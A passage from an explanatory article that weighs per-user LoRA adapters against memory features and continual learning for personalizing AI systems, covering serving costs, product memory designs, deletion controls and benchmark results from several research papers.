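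ELORA achieves these large gains by managing the separate caches better, but users still cannot share one. A provider could restore sharing by switching the adapter off for the standard instructions and applying it only to what follows. The cache for the instructions would then come from the base model and be the same for everyone. This might make ordinary adapters less accurate, since Li and colleagues found that leaving the adapter out of prefill altogether hurt accuracy much more than dropping it during the reply. The provider would probably have to train adapters from the start to work without being applied to the instructions.

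### Hundreds of busy adapters and millions of idle ones

The adapters in commercial use today mostly belong to products and businesses. Jaiswal and colleagues examined a week of October 2025 traffic at the unnamed company, which had over a thousand adapters in production. For one widely used base model in one region, the top five adapters received more than 70% of the requests. A company can give each such heavily used adapter its own server and merge it into the base model by computing W + AB in advance and serving the result as an ordinary model. A merged adapter adds no computation per token, but its server can no longer answer requests for anyone else.

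The remaining adapters each received well under 1% of the traffic, which is closer to what an individual's adapter would receive. But an adapter for a business product may have several requests in the same batch. A personal adapter usually has only one, so a batch of 100 requests from different users needs 100 adapters.

For a rough idea of what this would cost, suppose each of the million Llama 3 70B users in the earlier example now has a rank-64 adapter, and the server has to process the shared instructions again for every message.

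| Arrangement for a million users | Eight-GPU servers to write replies | Extra servers to process the shared instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everyone | 3 | Almost none |
| One adapter per user | 4 | 4 |
| One private copy per user, loaded instantly | About 170 | 4 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the eight servers in the middle row cost about 9 cents per user per month, compared with 3.5 cents for shared weights. Storing the adapter adds about 2 cents at the ordinary storage price used earlier, compared with $2.80 for a private copy. These estimates assume the hardware runs at its full rated speed. A real deployment would need several times as much hardware in every row. The slowdown that Li and colleagues measured might add another server or two to the middle row.

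Loading is manageable too, at least for this model. At any moment about 340 replies would be in progress, and their adapters would take up around 360 GB, spread over four servers with 640 GB of GPU memory each. But a million adapters take up more than a petabyte. If each server has 2 TB of ordinary memory, the four together can hold fewer than 1% of them, so when most people open the assistant after a break, their adapter will still be on disk. Fetching a 1.05 GB adapter over a link that carries 10 GB per second takes about a tenth of a second. Few users would notice that delay, and the provider could start the transfer when the user opens the app.

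Adapters for a mixture of experts can take much more memory. With full rank-64 adapters for Qwen3 30B-A3B, about 330 replies in progress would need about 2 TB of GPU memory for the adapters alone, or 26 H100s, while the base model fits on one. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, so a frontier company giving each user an adapter would almost certainly have to use a low rank, leave the experts out of the adapters, or build something like InfiniLoRA's separate server.

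The claim that adapters cost no more than the base model is not quite true when each user has their own. On a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, a personal adapter might cost two or three times as much to serve as the base model, mostly because of the lost cache and the extra reading. But the base cost is only a few cents, so even three times that is a small part of a $20 subscription. The serving cost alone does not explain why chatbot companies rarely offer personal adapters to consumers.

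### What companies charge and what they are withdrawing

Fireworks AI, which hosts models for developers, advertises serving hundreds of adapters on one base model at the base model's price, 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. It says speed and throughput approach 90% of the base model's. One customer, Cresta, which makes software for call centers, put thousands of adapters on a single cluster to tailor a feature to each client.

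This is good evidence that serving many adapters works commercially, but the price needs interpretation. The deployments that Fireworks AI describes run on GPUs that a customer rents or reserves at an hourly price that doesn't depend on how many adapters are loaded. If the adapters slow the GPUs down, the customer gets fewer tokens for the money. Cresta's reported hundredfold saving was relative to its earlier GPT-4 setup, and some of it presumably came from switching to a smaller model. Each of Cresta's adapters also serves a business with its own call-center staff. The translation agency's owner could rent a GPU on the same terms, but it would be idle nearly all day. She would need a company to pool her adapter with thousands of other people's on the same base model.

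OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers have until January 6, 2027. Eight days later, on January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including fine-tuned versions, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

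OpenAI explained the shutdown to developers in an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The email doesn't list the cost of hosting customers' models as a reason, although a company might not tell its customers if that were a factor.

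Other companies have so far not followed OpenAI. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI and customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Microsoft promised to continue fine-tuning for GPT-4o on its Foundry platform until at least the end of September 2026, but only for customers who had started by March 31. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, launched a service called Tinker in October 2025 that trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models. These products are all mainly for developers and organizations.

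Sawers reports a similar view of demand from Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI. Voss thinks a few companies, such as Cursor, are training models more than ever, while everyone else has moved to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model they don't change. That would explain why one company is closing a fine-tuning service while others still sell them.

Whether an adapter is cheaper to serve than a prompt depends partly on how many requests in a batch share the adapter. OpenAI can therefore be right both that prompts are cheaper and, in *Model optimization*, that fine-tuning allows shorter prompts, which "saves on token costs at scale". Each time Llama 3 70B writes a token, reading a rank-64 adapter takes as long as reading the KV cache for about 3,500 tokens of notes. If a business has 50 requests in the same batch, the server reads its adapter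 once for all of them, so the adapter may well be cheaper than a long prompt in every request. The translation agency's owner has one request in the batch, so the server reads the whole adapter just for her. If her preferences fit into 500 tokens of notes, those notes are cheaper to serve, and an adapter would be worth using only if it did something for her that the notes could not.

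## Memory features and per-user adapters compared

Most of what the translation agency's assistant has learned about its owner would fit on a page or two of notes, which is roughly how the large AI companies now store what they know about their users. Researchers have tested whether small models personalize better with notes or adapters. The scores are mostly close, and the better method varies with the task.

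### How a memory feature works

A memory feature can store text about a user as a list of facts, a summary, whole conversations, or notes the model writes for itself. Current products usually combine several of these.

The simplest memory feature is a list of facts. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a Gemini user can click "Add" in the settings and type what the assistant should remember. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a similar list of "saved memories", which holds details the user asked ChatGPT to remember and details ChatGPT saved because they seemed useful. The agency's invoice date would suit such a list well.

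A summary covers more information in less space. ChatGPT's "improved memory" continually updates a summary of what it has learned about a person. An older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, summarizes a user's chats every 24 hours and supplies the summary to each new conversation outside a project. That summary can be a day out of date, and any summary omits some information.

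Retrieval avoids this loss by keeping the original conversations and searching them for the few passages that best match the request. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can search a paying user's past chats this way, and the search is visible in the conversation. If the agency's owner asks how she reconciled her accounts in June, the search might find the full method, including details a summary would drop, but it might also find one of the two failed attempts.

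Claude's current memory relies on notes that it writes during a chat in a set of short files on separate topics, as described in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If the user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation. Claude also shares these notes with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud.

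Because memory features store text, a user's memories can be carried over to a different model. Anthropic has an experimental feature for exporting Claude's memory and importing memories from other companies' assistants. An adapter is much less portable because its matrices adjust the weights of one base model. A provider that replaces that model would normally have to retrain every user's adapter.

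### What users can see, edit and delete

Claude's users can read everything it remembers in a list of topics, and can edit or delete each topic. A correction applies to every later conversation. They can also pause memory, which keeps the notes but stops Claude from using or adding to them, or reset it, which deletes the notes permanently. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can choose to allow these, but Claude won't save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status even if they ask.

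ChatGPT's users see less of what it has stored. They can correct the memory summary, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. A "Sources" list may appear under a reply and show which chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to it, though this list may also be incomplete. On some plans, saved memories have a version history.

Deleting a fact can take several steps because it may be stored in more than one place. Suppose the owner tells ChatGPT that a client is close to bankruptcy and later wants that deleted. She has to delete the saved memory and the chat in which she first mentioned it, then check the summary, her files and any connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

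To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, a user must both delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app. Google explains that Gemini might otherwise find the information again in whichever one remains. In Claude, deleting a chat doesn't delete the notes that came from it. The older version of Claude's memory feature did remove deleted conversations from its summary, so the new design shows users their memories more clearly but adds a step when they want to erase something.

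On Claude's business plans, an organization's owners decide whether memory is available. Owners cannot view or edit an individual's memories in the product, but administrators can export them. If an owner turns memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organization. The audit log records that change but not members' edits to their own memories.

An adapter has no equivalent of a topic list. Nobody can pick out which of its millions of numbers hold a client's name, so removing a single fact would probably mean retraining the adapter without the examples that contained it. Deleting the whole adapter is easy, but the owner would lose everything else it had learned.

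Storing a user's history as numbers does not make it private. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* that someone might be able to reverse-engineer an adapter to infer sensitive information about its user. The privacy argument for adapters is stronger when the adapter and the base model both run on the user's device, but a memory feature on that device would have the same advantage.

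### Was ChatGPT's 2025 memory a form of fine-tuning?

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to all of a user's past conversations, according to *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. ChatGPT became noticeably better at recalling other sessions, and some people wondered whether OpenAI had begun fine-tuning a model or an adapter for each user.

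Users who probed the feature inferred that it had not, mainly because ChatGPT's recall of other sessions was all or nothing and seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. Retrieval would produce this pattern, since a passage is either in the context or not. Fine-tuning on all of someone's chats would more likely produce vague recall, with traces of many recent sessions in the same answer. ChatGPT also appeared to have a written description of the user, which suggested that it combined retrieval with a summary.

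Another argument was that with personal weights, OpenAI could no longer send requests to whichever server was free. This applies much less to adapters, because they load quickly.

The inference about recall is reasonable, but it is based on behavior. Fine-tuned models can memorize some facts exactly, and outsiders would find it hard to rule out a light adapter working alongside retrieval. OpenAI's current documentation supports the inference but doesn't settle it. In it, OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as the sources for memory, and describes ChatGPT as looking for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response. OpenAI mentions training only to improve its models in general, and users of personal accounts can turn this off. But the documentation describes the product in 2026, which may work differently from the 2025 version.

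### Retrieval and one adapter per user

Most of the research comparing these methods uses LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. Each question comes with records of one person's past behavior, and the right answer is what that person wrote or chose. The tasks include predicting how many stars someone gave a product, choosing the tag they gave a movie, and writing a headline or paper title as they would have. Researchers score the written answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the model's text and the person's own on a scale from 0 to 1.

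Retrieval alone helps on these tasks. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) reports that a well-tuned retriever improved scores by 1.0% to 33.8% over a model without personalization, averaging 15.3%.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each user an adapter instead, in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. Their method is called OPPU (One PEFT Per User, where PEFT covers adapters and similar techniques). They first trained Llama 2 7B to do each task using other people's data, then froze it and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each test user's history. The test users were about 100 people per task, chosen for having the longest histories. The table compares the adapter with adding the four most relevant records to the prompt.

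| Task and measure | No personalization | Retrieval | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited paper, accuracy | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| News category, accuracy | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Movie tag, accuracy | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Product rating, average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
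| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweet paraphrase, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Retrieval beat the adapter on five of the seven tasks, by 0.007 to 0.023. Tan, Zeng and colleagues say OPPU outperforms all the earlier methods, but this is true only when it is combined with retrieved records or a written profile. The adapter did clearly better on product ratings, where users had written about 960 reviews each. Training on a user's whole history can capture how generously they usually rate, which four retrieved reviews cannot show.

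A written profile can also capture a user's general tendencies. On the citation task, a model with a short profile of each user scored 0.756, well above both retrieval and the adapter. On product ratings, however, the profile increased the average error to 0.321.

Adapters seem most useful when nothing in the user's history resembles the new request. To test this, Tan, Zeng and colleagues kept only the 100 least similar records for each user. On paper titles, the score for retrieving one record fell from 0.505 to 0.475, about the same as no personalization, while the adapter's score fell from 0.519 to 0.493. If the translation agency bids for a public contract for the first time, it has no earlier bid to retrieve, but an adapter might still carry over the owner's habits of phrasing. On tweets, however, retrieval remained ahead even with the least similar records.

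### Faster and smaller adapters

OPPU took about 20 seconds to train each user's adapter in one set of tests, and would have to train again as the history grew. Profile-to-PEFT, the method that Tan, Zhang and colleagues developed, avoids this with a hypernetwork, which is a neural network that produces weights for another network. It works as follows:

1. The base model writes a summary of the user's history, and a retriever adds the records most relevant to the request.
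2. An embedding model turns this text into a list of numbers.
3. For each matrix that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork takes those numbers, together with a label for the matrix's position, and outputs the two thin LoRA matrices.

Training the hypernetwork on many users took about seven and a half hours. After that, it could produce an adapter for a new person in 0.57 seconds.

On Qwen2.5 7B, Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork averaged 0.580 accuracy on the classification tasks, compared with 0.568 for OPPU and 0.505 for a model without personalization. Putting the user's whole history into the prompt, a very simple method, scored 0.575, half a percentage point below the hypernetwork. On writing tasks, the hypernetwork's average ROUGE-1 was 0.322, compared with 0.310 for the whole-history prompt. For users unlike those in the training data, the whole-history prompt did slightly better on writing,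 at 0.334 to 0.326.

The larger difference was in speed. Profile-to-PEFT took 40 milliseconds per request, and reading the whole history took 462. A provider could reduce the second figure by storing the history's KV cache between requests, since most of the text stays the same.

A generated adapter cannot contain more about the user than the text it came from. When Profile-to-PEFT received only the written summary, its accuracy on the unfamiliar users fell from 0.581 to 0.562, so the summary supplied much of the information it used. It is less clear how much the gains depended on each user's own profile, because substituting a random user's profile lowered accuracy only to 0.570, while shuffling the profiles lowered it to 0.535.

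*MTA* (Merge-then-Adapt; Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is for people with too little history to train an adapter properly. It divides users into clusters and trains an adapter for the most active person in each. For a new user, it finds the two most similar of these people and averages their adapters, giving more weight to the closer match. It then trains a very small adapter on top of this average, using the new user's few examples.

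On Llama 3 8B, MTA cut the average error on product ratings to 0.198 stars, from 0.243 for OPPU and 0.396 for the best retrieval setting. On headlines it scored 0.240, against 0.214 for OPPU and 0.193 for retrieval. Its lead on the citation task is much weaker evidence. MTA's accuracy there was 0.542, against 0.509 for retrieval and about 0.5 for guessing. The published scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 118, which suggests that MTA got 64 right and retrieval got 60. The next-best adapter method would have got 63, yet Li, Zheng and colleagues mark MTA's lead over it as statistically significant.

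*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the numbers that represent the text inside the model and leaves the weight matrices alone. The researchers compared these numbers for requests with and without personal information. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, and part of the difference was common to all users. PerFit therefore learns a shift from all users first, then a smaller one for each person. It needed 92.3% fewer parameters than OPPU on average. With Llama 2 7B, it scored higher than OPPU on movie tags (0.630 to 0.600) and headlines (0.207 to 0.191), tied on product ratings, and scored lower on tweets (0.525 to 0.539).

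Liu and colleagues also report very low scores for retrieval, such as 0.169 for writing paper titles with four records. Tan, Zeng and colleagues got 0.499 with the same base model and number of records. PerFit's retrieval baselines scored lower because they used a model that had not been trained on the task. Training on other people's titles, without personalization, raised the score from 0.145 to 0.476, and PerFit's personalization raised it to 0.521. Most of the apparent gap between retrieval and PerFit therefore comes from training the model to write paper titles.

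### How much of an adapter is personal?

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, examined how much different people's adapters have in common. They took OPPU adapters for Llama 2 7B, each of which modifies 64 matrices. For each matrix, they found the 32 output directions that best described the changes in one group of users' adapters, then measured how well those directions described other users' adapters. If D is the change that a person's adapter makes to a matrix, and the columns of Q are the shared directions, the share they capture is

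‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²,

where ‖D‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in D, which the researchers call its energy. The 32 directions captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the energy, depending on the task. Since there are 4,096 possible directions, 32 random ones would capture only 0.78%.

The result shows that storing every adapter in full repeats a lot of structure. It doesn't show that more than half of each adapter is impersonal, because two people's adapters can use the same direction by different amounts or in opposite ways. Energy also measures the size of a change, which may not match its effect on the answers.

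In two further analyses, Sui and colleagues looked at what remained specific to each person. They measured how much strengthening each shared direction would help with a given request. Directions that helped one of a user's requests were somewhat more likely to help that user's other requests than another user's. But most of the variation, 82.7% for movie tags and 61.3% for news categories, was between requests from the same person, and a fixed adapter applies the same correction to all of a person's requests. They also found that a person's history contained a small correction that carried over to new requests. Restricting that correction to a space with eight dimensions per layer kept about a third of its benefit.

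They built these findings into a system called LINEUP, which has two stages. The first uses a bank of 32 small LoRA adapters, called factors, that it learns from many users together. The user's history selects a set of candidates, and the current request determines how to combine four of them. The change to each matrix is

D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄,

where each F is a factor and each w is its weight in the mixture. The second stage adds a correction Vc to the model's internal representation at a few layers. V is the same for all users, and c is a list of eight numbers for each person. LINEUP estimates c from the history and then refines it in ten training steps.

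Each user's OPPU adapter in this comparison has 4.19 million parameters (64 matrices × rank 8 × 8,192 parameters per rank). The next table gives Sui and colleagues' results for all methods on Llama 2 7B. Every method in it either starts from a model trained on the task or trains on the task itself.

| Method | Movie tag, accuracy | News category, accuracy | Product rating, error | Headline, ROUGE-1 | Paper title, ROUGE-1 | Tweet, ROUGE-1 |
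|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training only | 0.470 | 0.783 | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.477 | 0.520 |
| Retrieval, one record | 0.552 | 0.817 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| OPPU | 0.619 | 0.801 | 0.181 | 0.216 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| PerFit | 0.632 | 0.818 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.521 | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| MTA | 0.526 | – | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.537 | – |
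| LINEUP | 0.645 | 0.822 | 0.152 | 0.222 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP came first on every task, though its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.004 on news categories and headlines to 0.030 on tweets. The retrieval baseline used only one record. In Tan, Zeng and colleagues' tests, using four records raised accuracy on movie tags from 0.587 to 0.622, so better retrieval would probably narrow some of these gaps.

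The eight numbers account for a small part of the result. Without the second stage, LINEUP's accuracy on movie tags fell from 0.645 to 0.634. When Sui and colleagues also chose candidates at random instead of by the user's history, accuracy fell to 0.497. LINEUP therefore gets most of its personalization by using the history to choose among shared factors, so the system has to keep the history or something derived from it.

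LINEUP needs a small fraction of the storage that the other methods do. For 1,024 users of the product rating task, it would need 151 MB, compared with 22.5 GB for MTA and 18.1 GB for Per-Pcs, an earlier method that assembles each person's adapter from pieces of other people's. On the news task, OPPU would need 8.6 GB. These figures are calculated from parameter counts. Nearly all of LINEUP's 151 MB is shared, so each new user adds only 16 bytes.

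But storage was never the main cost, since even a million OPPU adapters of this size would take up only 8.4 TB, or about $170 a month at the storage price used earlier. LINEUP would also reduce how much data the GPU reads from its memory. With 100 users in a batch, the GPU would read 839 MB of OPPU adapters at each step, whereas it could read LINEUP's whole bank of factors, about 134 MB, once for everyone. This would cut the total read by only around 5%, because the GPU also has to read the base model, which is about 13.5 GB. The saving could be much greater for a mixture-of-experts model, because its adapters are larger.

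LINEUP might also complicate caching. Its mixture of factors depends on the request, so using a new mixture for each message in a long conversation would make the KV cache for earlier messages out of date. A provider could keep one mixture for the whole conversation, but that would lose some of the adjustment that Sui and colleagues found useful.

### How far these results extend

On headlines, OPPU's score hardly depended on how much of a user's history the adapter learned from, though it should depend heavily on that history if the gains are personal. When Sui and colleagues gave OPPU only one of each user's past headlines, it scored 0.215, compared with 0.216 for the full history of about 270. Training on the task alone scored 0.186. One headline might reveal the style of the user's publication, or the extra training might simply have made the model better at headlines. The pattern was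 more believable on news categories, where OPPU improved from 0.793 with one record to 0.801 with all of them, and retrieval improved from 0.750 to 0.817. With one record, retrieval did worse than no personalization, probably because the record was often irrelevant.

Each new method also tends to score best in the paper that introduces it. Profile-to-PEFT beat OPPU on movie tags by 0.442 to 0.391 in Tan, Zhang and colleagues' paper, but lost by 0.521 to 0.619 in Sui and colleagues' comparison. MTA beat OPPU in its own paper but lost to it on the same task in the later comparison. This is partly because MTA's paper tested people with short histories and the later comparison tested people with long ones. But differences in setup can change scores by more than many of the leads in these tables. Some of the tests are also small. LINEUP's lead over PerFit on product ratings is about two stars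 in total over 112 questions.

All these comparisons use base models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) states that learning from examples in the prompt works well in large models but lags behind fine-tuning in small ones. If so, tests on small models understate how well notes work in a frontier model. They could also understate how well adapters work there, but OpenAI's experience that newer models need less fine-tuning suggests that notes benefit more than adapters from a stronger model.

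The tasks also differ from an assistant's work. A movie tag is one of 15 choices, a headline is about ten tokens long, and each user appears in only one kind of task. The agency's assistant writes letters, sends invoices and reconciles accounts for the same person. An adapter trained on all of this work together might apply the tone of one client's letters to another's. A memory feature can make the same mistake if it retrieves the wrong note, but the owner can find and correct the note.

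Results on longer writing conflict. On product reviews, Sui and colleagues found that OPPU (0.346) and LINEUP (0.402) both scored higher than retrieval (0.322). Tan, Zhang and colleagues, using a different base model, found that a prompt with a written profile beat OPPU on reviews (0.308 to 0.266), and by a larger margin on essays about a given topic (0.292 to 0.208).

ROUGE is a poor measure of what the owner would care about. If the assistant writes "Dear Ms. Novak" to the client who prefers first names, the letter could still score well because it shares nearly every word with the one she would have written. Another letter might suit her but score badly because it uses different words. On Reddit posts and short essays, Tan, Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rate how well each text matched the user's profile. Profile-to-PEFT got the highest ratings, but they were only 2.21 and 2.03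 out of 5. A more useful test would follow people using a current model for months and measure how much they still had to correct.

Phones and laptops may suit adapters better than a frontier company's servers do. They run small models, which benefit less from a long prompt, and they have less memory and computing power for reading one. Android's built-in system for running language models already supports LoRA adapters. Training an adapter on a phone is generally too demanding, so the 2026 paper on phones proposes generating it with a hypernetwork instead. If the agency's owner ran an 8-billion-parameter model on her laptop, an adapter could well improve the letters it writes, and she could keep her invoice dates in a separate text file.

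## Models that keep updating their weights

The adapters in those tests learned from a fixed history. The translation agency's owner will take on new clients, lose old ones and change her mind about how to address clients, so an adapter trained on her letters in June would be partly out of date by December. She could have it retrained from time to time, but some researchers and companies want to go further and keep training a model on a person's or team's work for as long as they use it.

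### Engram's model for each team

The startup Engram is building such models for teams. Its founders are Dan Biderman, who led the 2024 research on how LoRA learns and forgets, and Jessy Lin, who studied continual learning at Meta. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview, they argue that today's models are intelligent enough for most work but know too little about the people they work for. A team can make up for this with long prompts and searches through its files. Biderman compares these to sticky notes, which are worth keeping, but a person returning to work the next day also has some sense of how to do things and where to look.

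Engram tries to train that sense into an adapter. It turns a team's documents and conversations with AI agents, taken from a workspace such as Notion, into training examples and keeps updating an adapter for that team. The model can still search and use tools. Engram needs direct access to the weights, so open models are the easiest for it to work with. It started with teams because they have collected more material than most individuals and keep it better organized. Lin imagines that everyone will eventually have their own model, since much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what someone else wants.

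Biderman says a trained model can use a hundredth as many tokens because it doesn't have to search for and reread the same files. The example in the interview is a thousandfold saving, with 100 tokens for an answer that would take the best frontier models 100,000. Biderman gave no measurements for either figure, and the saving depends on what the trained model is compared with. An agent that reads through a company's files for every question might well use 100,000 tokens, but if the agency's assistant reads 500 tokens of notes, an adapter can save at most those 500.

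Biderman also said that the KV cache for one Wikipedia article can take up 80 GB, nearly as much as the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. That is far too high for an article of a few tens of kilobytes, which has roughly 10,000 tokens and would need about 3 GB of cache on Llama 3 70B. But published work supports Biderman's broader point that a cache is a bulky way to store the information in a text.

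### What Cartridges achieved

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained small KV caches to replace the large ones that a model produces when it reads a long document. Neither of Engram's founders is an author, but the paper has a similar idea, which is to do more computation in advance so that each later request costs less. A cartridge is a kind of adapter that changes only the cache's keys and values.

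The cartridge starts as the ordinary cache for the first part of the document. The model then reads the document in short pieces and holds conversations with itself about them, following general prompts to summarize, ask questions or suggest uses. Training adjusts the cartridge Z to minimize

Σ KL( p(next token | c, x) ‖ p_Z(next token | x) ),

where c is a piece of the document, x is the conversation so far, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In other words, the model with the cartridge learns to continue each conversation as it would if it had the relevant piece of the document in its context.

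On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of answers from the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. A server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second for users with different documents. The cartridges had to be trained on the self-made conversations. When Eyuboglu and colleagues instead trained one to predict the document's own text, it could reproduce the text almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions.

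They also tried storing the documents in LoRA adapters, but this lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB. With cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3%.

These results support the founders' claim that training can replace a lot of rereading, but they don't establish the hundredfold figure. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured memory and speed, not how many tokens an agent uses over a day's work. They also used documents that stayed the same, while a team's files change every day. Training one cartridge for Llama 8B took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or $8 at the rental price used earlier.

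### When training costs less than rereading

Suppose an adapter lets each request leave out L tokens of context that would have cost p dollars each. Serving the adapter adds a dollars to each request, and each update costs T dollars to train. If the user makes n requests between updates, the context would cost nLp and the adapter costs na + T. The adapter is therefore cheaper when

n(Lp − a) > T.

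If the adapter replaces 100,000 tokens at $0.50 per million, it saves 5 cents of context per request. With a at 1 cent and T at $2, the net saving is 4 cents per request, and the update pays for itself after 50 requests. The agency's owner, at 30 requests a day, would reach that in two days. A team of 20 people who each made 30 requests a day would save $24 a day, easily enough to cover a new update every night. If the update cost $8, as a cartridge did, the owner would need 200 requests, or about a week.

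The answer depends heavily on the price of context. Some providers charge about a tenth of the usual price for text they have already processed and cached. The 100,000 tokens would then cost half a cent, which is less than the one cent assumed for a, so the adapter would never pay for itself. That assumption may be too high, though. The earlier estimates for Llama 3 70B imply an extra serving cost of about a twentieth of a cent per message, or perhaps 0.2 cents once real hardware falls short of its rated speed. At 0.2 cents, the adapter would break even after 42 requests at the full context price and 667 at the cached price.

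L also has to be the saving over the best alternative, and a short set of notes is cheaper than an adapter at any of these values of a. The financial case is therefore strongest for a team whose agents keep rereading a large body of material that nobody can condense. Lin made a similar argument when Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, asked whether caching solved the problem. Lin said it did to some extent, but that a model that only looks things up won't notice a connection nobody asked it to look for. The formula doesn't account for this claimed difference in quality.

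### Gwern's Guardian Angels

In *Guardian Angels* (2025), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, proposes an LLM that imitates one person's values, tastes and judgment well enough to act for them. The person would decide what is worth doing and answer a few hard questions, while the model did the work and screened their messages for scams. Gwern thinks today's chatbots can't do this because their training has given them one bland personality, and because their weights are frozen, so corrections don't last and time spent making them is wasted.

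The proposed model would update its weights in real time through dynamic evaluation, a technique from the 2010s. As the owner's writing arrives, the model predicts each next token, compares its prediction with the token she wrote, and adjusts its weights to make that token more likely. It also sends her questions when its predictions are uncertain and trains on her answers. If she changes "Dear Ms. Novak" to "Dear Jana", the model trains on the correction within moments, and it might send a question about whether Jana's colleagues prefer first names too.

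Gwern estimates that a model that keeps updating its weights costs at least three times as much to run as a frozen one. Producing an output takes one pass through the network, and working out how to change the weights takes about as much computation as two more. Gwern would also like to run several versions of the model side by side, because disagreement between them shows where the model is uncertain. The essay puts the cost of three versions at more than six times that of one frozen model, though three versions at three times each would cost nine times as much.

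Computation may not be the main expense. In the formula, real-time updates make *T* tiny and *a* large, because a model whose weights change with every token is hard to serve in a batch. Gwern acknowledges this and suggests saving up several updates before applying them. Gwern also expects the model to work around the clock, directing other agents, so its hardware would rarely be idle. Even so, Gwern recommends planning for more than $1,000 a month. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1,000 a month rents about two-thirds of an H100, which isn't enough to hold a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, let alone train it.

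Guardian Angels are still a proposal. The essay, last revised in June 2026, describes a first prototype planned for that summer, a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing, including more than a million chat messages. One test would be whether it could turn a single sentence into an essay that Gwern would publish unchanged. Few people have written nearly that much, so success with Gwern's writing would not show that the method works for the owner of a translation agency. Gwern argues that well-chosen questions can replace much of the missing text.

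### Would a longer context be enough?

In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Patel, Amodei argued that models may not need to keep updating their weights. He said that training on a very broad range of material already gives a model more knowledge than any person has, and that the model can then learn about a particular job from its context. A million tokens, he noted, is days or weeks of reading for a human. He thought broad training and learning from context "may just be enough" for AI that could do the work of a "country of geniuses in a data center". He wasn't certain, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

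Amodei's main evidence came from programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large codebase, but a coding agent reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complained that it lacked a year's experience at the company.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records nearly everything the engineer needs to know. His video editors learn his tastes over many months, and nobody writes those tastes down. He said language models did a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from his transcripts, but he could not help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei expected a future model to study the old episodes, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and to ask questions. That might well work, but only if the model knows which records to look at, and Biderman considers this requirement the main weakness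 of retrieval.

Patel also doubted that contexts would grow long enough, since they had lengthened little in the previous two years and models seemed to get worse at using very long ones. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said that a model gets worse when its developer trains it on shorter contexts than it later has to handle. Even so, a million tokens of cache would take up about 300 GB on Llama 3 70B, twice as much as the weights, and Biderman expects individuals to generate tens of millions of tokens a day before long. Newer models can have more compact caches, but somebody would still have to choose what to leave out.

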